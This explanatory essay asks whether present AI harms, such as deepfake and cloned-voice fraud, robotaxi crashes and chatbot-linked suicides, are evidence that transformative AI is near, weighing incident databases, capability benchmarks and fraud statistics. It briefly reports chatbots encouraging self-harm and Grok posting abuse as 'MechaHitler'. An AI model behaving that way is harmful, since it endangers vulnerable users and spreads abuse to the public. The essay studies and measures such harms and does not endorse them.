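# Whether present AI harms are evidence of progress toward transformative AI

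## What it would mean for a harm to be a milestone

Artificial intelligence (AI) already causes harm. Criminals clone voices to defraud families and companies. People make sexual deepfakes (a deepfake is synthetic or altered video, image or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not). Hackers use AI agents to carry out parts of their attacks, and some people have killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. The milestone claim, which many observers hold, is that these harms are steps on a gradual path to transformative AI and therefore evidence that it is approaching. Transformative AI means AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

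How serious a harm is doesn't determine whether it is evidence of progress toward transformative AI. A fraud can ruin its victim even if we learn almost nothing from it about where the technology is heading. We may learn a lot from a model passing a difficult test, although that hurts nobody.

### Transformative AI

The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who was giving the background to a plan by the funder Open Philanthropy to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that sets off a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Since that leaves a great deal to judgment, he added a more detailed version with three routes, any of which would do:

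- AI systems could perform every necessary function of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition.
- AI systems could do, at about the cost of hiring people, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of its wages.
- An AI-centred technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main driver.

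None of these requires a humanlike mind. Open Philanthropy later wrote that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, perhaps partly because it sounds similar to talk of a "4th industrial revolution".

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) tries to sort out the looser uses of "transformative AI". It counts a change as transformative only if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. It then separates three levels. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI changes most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and a pervasive rise in productivity would be a key sign of it. Radically transformative AI changes the measures of human progress and well-being, on the scale of the agricultural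 or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's term and the milestone claim both correspond to the radical level.

Most present harms do not register on this scale. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave racial and gender bias in AI systems out of their framework because societies can reverse it to a significant degree. By the same test, even a large wave of phone fraud is a crime problem rather than a small transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also think narrowly transformative effects could come from wider use of existing abilities alone, and give AI-driven surveillance as an example. So even a harm that permanently changed policing might not be evidence of any new AI ability.

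A loose definition of "transformative" makes the milestone claim trivially true. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* collects uses of the word that range from effects AI already has on industries to Karnofsky's revolution. Under the weakest of these, today's harms are already part of the transformation, so there is nothing left to predict.

### The claim at its strongest

The best version of the argument is roughly as follows. Capability, meaning what an AI system can do when tested, rises by degrees, so weaker systems exist before stronger ones. Companies release these weaker systems, which cause smaller harms because the damage a system can do grows with its capability. If transformative AI is coming, harms should therefore start small and grow, and people now report small, growing harms.

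In practice, the inference can be much shorter. In *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz lists several new models and "another rise in the number of cyber incidents", then says readers can see why people think "things are accelerating and escalating quickly". He groups the incidents with the model releases as reasons for that impression.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone asked whether smaller transformations should precede larger ones, and called the question underexplored. Their historical examples are mixed. Steam power and the domestication of plants each began as a single technology and led to a revolution, while nuclear weapons transformed war but did not directly lead to a broader transformation. They also allowed that a radical innovation could transform society "without any lower-level impacts serving as warning signs".

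The argument fails as a deduction. A cough is rarely the start of a pandemic, even though every pandemic begins with a few people coughing. Small harms could still be evidence of progress toward transformative AI, but only if they would be noticeably less likely in a world where transformative AI is far away.

Whether a harm is a milestone also depends on what it is supposed to show: that AI is capable of something, that transformative AI is near, or that the path to it is gradual. If a caller uses a cloned voice to talk a woman out of her savings, the call is good evidence that software can produce a voice convincing enough to fool one frightened person over a phone line. But the evidence comes late, because the software existed before anyone misused it and first had to spread into use. This spread, called diffusion, can continue after capability stops rising. Some harms are evidence of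 incapability, such as those caused by a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. The Centre for Future Generations describes AI performance as a landscape of peaks and valleys and recommends judging transformative potential by the peaks, whereas the chatbot's harms come from a valley.

Concluding from the call that transformative AI is near requires a further premise that links voice cloning to how much progress remains. Voice cloning is not on any of Karnofsky's three routes, whereas an agent that does a scientist's job plainly is.

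The milestone argument already assumes that progress is gradual, so using a harm to establish this would be circular. Small early harms are compatible with a later leap. Gradual progress also does not guarantee time to react. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects extremely fast progress even though its model has no jumps. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every millimetre but which nobody should ski down.

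### How far one harm should move a belief

The standard tool for weighing evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that transformative AI is near, then reads about a voice-cloning scam. If transformative AI is near, the probability of such a scam is 0.95. If it is decades away, the probability is still 0.90, because cheap voice software and criminals exist either way. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, which moves the person's belief from 50% to about 51%.

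Now suppose a different event has probability 0.6 if transformative AI is near and 0.2 if it is not. The ratio is 3, so even odds become three to one, and belief rises to 75%. This event is less likely than the scam under either hypothesis, but it is better evidence because its probability depends more on which hypothesis is true. Showing that an event is what we would expect if transformative AI were coming is therefore only half of an argument. The harder half is showing that the event would be less likely otherwise.

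On the same invented numbers, a world with no voice-cloning scams would have probability 0.05 if transformative AI is near and 0.10 if it is not, so seeing no scams would lower the belief that it is near from 50% to 33%. The scams that did occur are very weak evidence because nearly everyone should have expected them.

There has been far more than one scam, but even 300 phone frauds cannot prove that an industrial revolution is coming. Multiplying together 300 ratios of about 1.06, one for each fraud, gives absurd odds of about 11 million to one (using the unrounded ratio), which would settle the matter.

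Multiplying the scams' likelihood ratios is valid only if the scams are independent once the hypothesis is fixed, so that learning of one makes the next no more likely. They are not independent, because they all result from the release of cheap voice-cloning software. The invented probabilities should therefore apply to the software, with a 0.95 chance that it exists if transformative AI is near and a 0.90 chance if it is not. If 300 scams are practically certain once the software exists, whether or not transformative AI is near, the likelihood ratio for all 300 together is 0.95 / 0.90. Belief ends at 51%, the same as after the first scam. Each later scam has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because anyone who knew about the first already expected the rest.

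Incident databases log events that somebody attributes at least partly to an AI system, and a thousand entries can amount to only a handful of independent observations. Many small harms might still do enormous damage. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that together they could wear a society down until it collapses, which is a different claim from saying that they show what is coming. People call a single dramatic event a warning shot when they take it to show, before a catastrophe, that the catastrophe is possible, but a possible catastrophe isn't necessarily near.

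### Measuring progress directly

Anyone who wants to know how far AI has come can also look at measurements made for the purpose. None of them is clean.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, it reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, and Zvi reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches it. The points have no natural unit, but Epoch AI likens a gap of 8 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index does not measure whether a model's work meets a workplace's standards. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

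*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports horizons of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that the top figure was up to 16 hours by May, but objected that succeeding half the time is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software.

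The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists the differences that METR concedes: a computer can score every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) partly addressed these differences for METR's November update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks, on which some abilities keep improving exponentially. The models did badly on work that required judgment. For example, METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations that the models designed for them useful.

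The measure closest to Karnofsky's scientist route is how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on 11 weeks of work by a small team on the company's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI) summarizes the result as Anthropic improving its models on easily measured tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3. It adds that METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

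That number is less certain than it sounds. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's own benchmark index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the factor falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

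Other measurements support the same conclusion, but only for narrow tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, but everyone was optimising the same script. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and describes humans as "still central". But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's internal data that the length of real tasks the company's agents can complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than optimistic extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

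A transformation of the economy would eventually have to appear in productivity. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1% over the previous year, a rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. That rate shows no sign of a transformation, but it also reflects everything else that affects the economy, and it would not capture AI abilities that firms have not yet learned to use.

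Given measurements like these, one more scam adds almost no evidence about capability. Anyone who knows that AI agents can do hours of skilled programming already knows that software can imitate a voice. Harms provide more evidence about who has the tools and how carelessly people deploy them.

### Fast capability, slow spread

If AI mattered enormously but transformative AI were still decades away, there would be many AI harms. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes such a world. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. They argue that inventing AI methods, building applications and getting people and firms to adopt them can each happen only so fast. Factories had electric power for nearly 40 years before the gains showed up in productivity statistics,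 because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, especially where errors could do serious harm. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Headline adoption figures can also mislead. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold however fast AI methods improved, because the effects come from deployment.

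The AI Futures Project replies that they are watching the wrong adopters. Hospitals are cautious, but the most aggressive users set the pace, and doctors had begun consulting ChatGPT without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. Its most vivid example is an AI harm. In 2025 the chatbot Grok, built into the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions after it returned. The AI Futures Project uses the episode as evidence about adoption, namely that people put up with unreliable AI. It is decent evidence of that, but it would be poor evidence that Grok was close to transforming anything.

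The group argues more broadly that slow adoption by hospitals hardly matters if AI labs adopt their own tools immediately and use them to build better ones. It expects a self-improvement loop within two to ten years that produces AI capable enough to make the usual obstacles irrelevant.

Evidence from late 2026 gives each side some support. METR's findings at Anthropic fit the AI Futures Project's account of the labs, while the productivity figures are consistent with what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect for everyone else. AI may also be spreading faster. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily AI use has more than doubled and that prices for a given level of performance are falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. Doubled use could by itself double the number of harms, even if the models' capabilities stayed the same.

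Scams cannot settle this dispute, because both sides predict them. A measurement, the METR assessment, did move forecasts in November 2026. According to Zvi in *AI #194*, the baseline scenario of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project after the assessment had AI begin rapidly improving itself in 2027. Zvi takes that possibility seriously but thinks people updated too much.

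## Rising counts of AI incidents

People who claim that AI harms are growing usually cite the total from one of two public incident databases. Both totals have risen steeply since 2023. They would rise if the milestone claim were true, but they would also rise for other reasons, such as more people using AI or more journalists writing about it.

### How an event gets into a database

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which opened in 2020, relies on volunteers to send in news articles and the occasional court filing or social media post. Human editors decide whether each one describes harm or near harm involving an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions. Most contributors submit cases they come across in their reading rather than searching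 for them, so the size of the database depends a good deal on what a hundred or so people happen to read.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates this work in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Software collects clusters of news articles in many languages, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and irrelevant stories. When Mengesha and colleagues checked in 2026, the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AIID held 1,460 incidents.

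The monitor also counts many events more than once, because articles about the same event can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart. It also lists general trend stories as if they were events. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and trend stories. The AIID can instead undercount, because a single entry may cover hundreds of instances of a harm.

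Nobody has settled what counts as one AI incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as open questions whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count the harm when one model hurts people across many separate deployments. Definitions also differ, with the AIID accepting near misses and the OECD requiring actual harm.

Most harms never reach either database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through first. The harm has to be detectable, and somebody has to recognise that AI was involved. A record has to survive and reach a person willing to report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition.

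The losses at each filter multiply. If half of all cases passed each of the six filters (an invented figure), one harm in 64 would be recorded. If people then got better at recognising AI's involvement, so that three quarters of cases passed that filter instead of half, the number of recorded incidents would rise by 50% without any additional harm.

The filters also favour some harms over others. A fatal robotaxi crash in the United States will almost certainly be recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may be replaced years later without anyone having identified the problem. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the press may over-report sensational and easily understood cases, such as deepfake impersonations. It adds that slow harms, such as a gradual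 loss of critical thinking, rarely appear because both of its source databases define an incident as a single event.

Reporting laws do little to fill the gap. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to publish the reports. California's law covers only a few leading developers and the most serious incidents. For now, the counts in both databases mostly reflect news coverage.

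### The totals and their readers

The AIID figures below for 2024 and 2025 come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The 2023 figure comes from an earlier edition, as cited in Williams and Scurrell's *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). The OECD figures come from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) and combine incidents with hazards.

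| Period | AIID incidents | OECD monitor, incidents and hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149 | – |
| 2024 | 233 | about 2,700 |
| 2025 | 362 | about 4,600 |
| January to August 2026 | – | more than 4,600 |

Until 2022 the AIID recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year. Its annual total grew by 56% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. The OECD total grew by about 70% in 2025, and its count for the first eight months of 2026 exceeded that for all of 2025. None of these figures is final, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the AIID keeps updating its totals, including those for past years.

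The overview of Stanford HAI's report cites the rise in AI incident counts as a sign that responsible AI is "not keeping pace with AI capability". The chapter that contains the data instead compares responsible AI with the speed of deployment. This difference matters for the milestone claim because deployment can speed up while capability stands still.

Williams and Scurrell also think the rise shows that AI is being deployed faster than safety checks can keep up, and they call the totals severe underestimates because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents. The World Internet Conference concludes that AI risks are turning from technical possibilities into recurring real harms, but it notes in a footnote that coverage, reporting biases and changes in collection methods all affect the totals, so growth in records is not the same as growth in harm. In *AI adoption is outpacing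 the safeguards around it*, the trade publication Help Net Security attributes the same figures to wider real-world use of AI, where small errors surface quickly.

None of these interpretations is about how close transformative AI is, and the totals alone can't tell us which of them is right.

The databases draw on news reports, and claims based on them can also end up back in the news. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AIID published an informal blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud a "default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* ran a headline about deepfake fraud on an industrial scale and attributed it to a "study".

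### What a count is made of

Abraham and colleagues and Mengesha and colleagues both break a raw count into the same three factors:

*recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance of being reported*

Exposure is the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per exposure is the amount of harm divided by that number.

The growth factor of the AIID total is the product of the growth factors for AI use, harm per use, and the chance that a harm is reported. From 2024 to 2025 the total grew by a factor of 1.55, to 362, which is consistent with different combinations of these changes. If AI use doubled over that year and the chance of being reported stayed the same, harm per use fell by 22%. If use and harm per use both stayed flat, the average harm became 55% more likely to reach the database.

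The strongest version of the milestone claim holds that the damage a system can do grows with its capability. This is a claim about harm per exposure, which also depends on safeguards, human supervision and what people are trying to do with the system. Greater capability can reduce harm per exposure, because a model that invents fewer facts misleads honest users less often. It can also increase harm by helping fraudsters write more persuasive emails.

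Li and colleagues read 499 cases of incidents involving generative AI, drawn from the AIID and a similar repository, and recorded every failure that seemed to have contributed to each one. They counted 301 failures in how people used the systems, 198 of which were malicious use. Another 118 were failures in development and evaluation, most often because a system had fabricated information. A further 112 concerned design, mainly how developers had collected data, and nine concerned how they had released a product.

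Malicious use requires a tool that is good enough, but once one is available, the number of cases depends largely on how many people want to misuse it. Incidents in which a system makes things up result from its limitations, so better models should reduce that part of the total. Li and colleagues worked from news reports and often could not establish causes. If deepfakes are over-reported, so is malicious use. Their numbers are therefore a rough guide to what is in the databases and a less reliable guide to AI harm in general.

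The kinds of incidents in the databases may also have changed. An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI found that most were not malicious and that the victim was usually the person using the system. Among generative AI incidents, Li and colleagues found that malicious use was the most common failure and that most victims had never used the system. A total that combines a wrongful insurance denial with a faked video of a politician does not clearly measure progress.

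### Checking the database against mandatory reports

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check an incident count based on news reports against official records. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year, and penalizes those that don't. Media attention shouldn't affect these records much, and the mileage shows how much the cars are driven, a measure of exposure that almost every other kind of AI lacks.

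Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the AIID's self-driving incidents, month by month. They report an overlap of 85 months, but the dates they give, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74. The AIID never listed more than four incidents in a month, while California had as many as 22 collisions.

The correlation between the two series was 0.123, where 1 means they rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. One series therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Slow reporting was not the main reason the correlation was weak. Shifting one series by two months raised it to 0.199, but no shift of up to six months in either direction made it statistically significant.

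They also sorted the months of each series into phases, which run from no known occurrence through rapid expansion to rare and under control. The two series received the same label in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1:

*kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062*

The AIID had no incidents in 54% of the months, while California had collisions in every month, so the labels for those months could not agree. In the remaining 39 months, the labels agreed in about 13, compared with about eight expected by chance.

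An algorithm that looks for abrupt changes did a little better. It found five in the collision reports and three in the AIID series, and two of them coincided. The shifts that appeared only in the collision reports were in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023. They probably reflect changes in testing during the pandemic and the suspension of operations at the robotaxi company Cruise.

This comparison may understate the database's reliability. Its self-driving incidents include a few from outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision, so the two series may not cover quite the same cars. California also collects reports of collisions too minor for newspapers to mention. And with so few incidents a month, the AIID series is mostly noise. Categories with more entries might be more reliable, but they are harder to check. The deepfake series in the same study, for instance,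 has no official record to compare it with.

Still, self-driving crashes are among the harms most likely to get through all six filters. If the monthly totals are almost useless for judging how many crashes there were, or whether the number was rising or falling, they are unlikely to work for harms that get less press.

The individual reports were more useful than the totals. Abraham and colleagues could tell from the reports when the robotaxi company Waymo appeared on California's roads, and when Cruise followed and later withdrew. They did this without the state's data, but the test was not blind because they had also analysed that data for the same paper.

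They also divided the AIID incidents by miles driven for the four years with mileage data. The number of incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles drifted downwards. They conclude that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. That may well be right, but this decline is weak evidence for it, because a slope this steep would turn up about 27% of the time even with no real trend.

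### More crashes from better cars

The US road safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 of these crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which damaged property without injuring anyone. They estimate that the cars' mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million over the same period. So although the number of crashes nearly doubled, crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.4.

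The mileage is the least certain part of the calculation. An industry association publishes cumulative totals at irregular intervals, and Waymo announces round numbers, such as 100 million miles in July 2025 and 200 million in February 2026. Mengesha and colleagues interpolated between these figures. To estimate the whole industry's mileage from Waymo's, they assumed that Waymo's market share was the average of 49% (its share of the association's mileage) and 68% (its share of the crash reports).

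The crash rate falls with either share, but the size of the drop differs. With a share of 68%, the 2025 mileage would be roughly 137 million and the rate about 7.5 crashes per million miles. With 49%, the mileage would be about 234 million and the rate about 4.4. The rate would not have fallen if the cars had driven only about 108 million miles or fewer in 2025.

The crash reports are also flawed, since several companies may report the same crash. Mengesha and colleagues report medium confidence. When they simulated the uncertainty in all four numbers, they found a 91% probability that mileage grew while crashes per mile fell. Moving to easier roads could also lower the crash rate without any improvement in the software.

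If the figures are roughly right, the system improved and harm per mile fell, but recorded crashes nearly doubled because the cars drove more miles. Someone who saw only the crash count would conclude that the cars had become more dangerous. The count also leaves out any crashes that human drivers would have had on the same miles. Improved capability probably did contribute to the higher total, because it helped companies put more cars on the road.

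This calculation is possible only because someone records the miles. Mengesha and colleagues tried a similar calculation for AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake scams but could not reach a classification for either, because attackers do not declare their attempts and most failed attacks go unreported.

### Use against incidents across the industry

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sought a measure of risk per use for advanced AI as a whole, similar to road deaths per mile. The study comes from an AI insurance company working with other insurers and outside researchers, and insurers have an interest in knowing whether that risk is rising.

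Two indices, each set to 1 in 2023, compare the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use. The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, moderation figures from OpenAI, and moderation figures from Anthropic. The usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on access to models, which is given double weight. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per unit of use had fallen by about 80%.

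The direction of this result does not depend on any single series. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after removing each series and each pair of series, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The exception relied heavily on company data that barely existed in 2023.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the incident index means little. It mixes harms that occurred with harms that companies prevented, for example by banning accounts, and with allegations in lawsuits. It has only three yearly data points, and several series lack figures for 2023. Businesses rarely disclose their own AI failures. Trout and colleagues also suspect that the AIID misses a growing share of incidents, because AI failures stop being news as AI becomes routine.

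Dividing the number of reported incidents by the amount of AI use adjusts for exposure, but the result still depends on both how often use causes harm and how likely that harm is to be reported. The ratio would fall if AI became safer, or if journalists lost interest and reported a smaller share of incidents.

The usage index has weaknesses too. Business spending on models grew 25-fold, but businesses did not necessarily rely on AI 25 times as much. The comparison closest to like-for-like uses only OpenAI's data. From 2024 to 2025, its moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and ChatGPT messages by a factor of 5.8, so moderation figures per message fell by only about an eighth. Better detection may have hidden a larger improvement, because a company that looks harder for violations will find more of them. Use almost certainly grew faster than recorded incidents, but this evidence is far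 too weak to show an 80% improvement in safety.

Trout and colleagues also think that the worst incidents are getting worse. Their examples run from a chatbot inventing a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits in 2025. A count gives each incident equal weight, so the totals might not reflect a real change in severity. Worsening severity seems like better evidence for the milestone claim, but greater exposure alone could produce it. Even with the same model, the worst of a billion conversations will tend to be worse than the worst of a million.

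### Growing use as a sign of diffusion

Defenders of the milestone claim can accept all of this and still reasonably argue that growing exposure is a sign that the transformation is under way, because AI cannot transform society unless people use it. Even Narayanan and Kapoor trace AI's effects to its deployment, so rising exposure is worth watching by their account too.

AI use is spreading. The World Internet Conference cites a 2026 McKinsey survey covering 97 countries in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one business function. It also cites EU statistics showing that adoption rose across industries between 2023 and 2025, reaching more than 40% of firms in information and communication.

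This is good evidence against the view that AI is a fad. It is much weaker evidence that transformative AI is near, because AI should also be spreading if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, so the likelihood ratio is probably not far above 1. Like the 2024 adoption figures, these surveys measure breadth better than depth.

Incident counts are a poor measure even of diffusion. Self-driving mileage more than tripled in 2025 while crashes less than doubled, so the crash count understated how fast the cars were spreading. Crash counts add nothing about diffusion once the mileage is known. The best sign of technical progress in the national figures is the fall in crashes per mile, which is evidence only about driving.

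## Fraud with deepfakes and cloned voices

Nobody records how many fraudulent calls criminals make, so fraud figures lack a denominator like the mileage that made the robotaxi figures useful. Fraud still looks like a promising place to find milestones, because software for cloning voices and faces has improved and fraud costs people billions of dollars a year. If harms track AI's progress, better fakes should lead to bigger thefts, or at least more of them.

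### Two thefts

In January 2020, a caller who sounded like a company director persuaded a manager to transfer $35 million. The digital forensics researcher Hany Farid (2024) described the case to a US Senate committee in *Protecting Consumers from Artificial Intelligence Enabled Fraud and Scams*. According to Farid, the victim was a bank in the United Arab Emirates, the manager knew the director and had done business with him, and the voice turned out to be synthetic.

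The cloned voice was only part of the deception. According to investigators in the Emirates, the caller talked about a company takeover, and the manager also received emails, apparently from the director and a lawyer, that fitted the story. Fraudsters had used forged emails long before anyone could clone a voice. A simple control failed, because the manager identified the director by ear and that was enough to release $35 million.

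It is unclear how much of this anyone ever proved. Farid cites no recording, forensic test or verdict, and a good human mimic could have made the same call. The claim about the voice comes from a document in which Emirati investigators asked the United States to help trace some of the money, so it is an allegation, not a court's finding.

In early 2024, fraudsters faked faces as well as voices. An employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering consultancy, transferred HK$200 million (about $25 million) after a video conference with deepfakes of senior executives. IBTimes UK's *What Is a Deepfake?* reports that the fraudsters had recreated the executives from publicly available video and audio.

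The Hong Kong police said that the employee suspected phishing when a message about a secret transaction arrived, but stopped suspecting it after the deepfaked video call. The rest of the scheme was an old one, in which someone posing as a boss tells a subordinate to make a confidential payment. The company's controls allowed one employee to approve several transfers based on a meeting that the fraudsters had arranged. A call to head office on a known number would probably have stopped the theft.

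The evidence for AI's role is stronger here than in the 2020 case, because both the police and Arup said publicly that the voices and images were fake. Neither statement shows how good the fakes were.

The earlier fraud used cruder technology, but its reported loss was $10 million larger than that of the fraud four years later. Two cases can't establish a trend, but using the sums to measure AI progress would imply that AI got worse over those four years. The size of a theft depends largely on how much money the deceived person can move. In a similar 2019 fraud that also used a synthetic voice, a British company lost only $243,000.

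Farid told the senators that these cases were "almost certainly the canaries in the coal mine". He was reasonably predicting more frauds of this kind as synthetic audio and video improved, but he did not present this as a forecast about transformative AI.

He also described a case in which an ordinary check exposed the fraud. In early 2023 a mother heard what sounded like her teenage daughter in distress, and the caller demanded $50,000 to spare the girl's life. The voice was good enough to frighten her, but she phoned her husband and learned that their daughter was safe at home.

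### What the 2025 loss figures count

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) adds up the complaints people file with the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the bureau began labelling complaints that contain information about AI. The percentages below give the labelled complaints' share of all complaints of the same type, and their share of the losses from that type.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Of which mention AI | Losses | Of which in complaints that mention AI |
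|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.65 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.05 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | 574 (1.2%) | $2.13 billion | $19 million (0.9%) |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.88 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |

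The category closest to the Arup theft is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as executives or suppliers to obtain a payment. Only about one in 180 complaints in this category mentions AI. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to distress scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a frightened relative.

The FBI argues that the gap between total investment losses and those labelled as involving AI shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved. Some surely don't, but the same gap would appear if most of these scams had used no AI. The label can also include scams that didn't use AI. One scam in the AIID promoted a fake cryptocurrency platform called "Quantum AI", and anyone who complained about it by name would have mentioned AI even if the criminals had used none.

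Most of the investment losses, $7.2 billion, came from cryptocurrency scams. Victims meet someone online who persuades them over weeks or months to send money to a fake trading platform. The FBI says criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these scams and force trafficked people to carry them out. AI can generate thousands of such conversations, and some of these groups may use it for that, but the scams also work without it.

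The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, collects fraud reports from consumers directly and through other organisations. In 2025 it received 3 million reports, with losses totalling $15.9 billion. This total covers all kinds of fraud, whether or not they involved AI. Reported losses were 27% higher than in 2024, when they were $12.5 billion. The number of reports rose by roughly 15%, so the average reported loss grew by only about 10%. In testimony to Congress, the FTC attributed the rise in losses since 2020 largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

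Over the same year, the research firm Javelin Strategy & Research found that scam losses fell by 45%, from $19.5 billion to $10.7 billion. In Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing*, Suzanne Sando, who wrote the study, attributes the drop to scammers increasingly stealing information instead of money, which sets up later fraud that the year's losses do not include. The number of people in whose names criminals opened new accounts rose by 31%, which fits her explanation but does not prove it.

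Javelin and the FTC must be using different definitions, because the losses people reported to the FTC exceed Javelin's estimate of all scam losses, even though most victims never contact a federal agency. Comparing the two percentages is therefore little help in judging whether fraud got better or worse.

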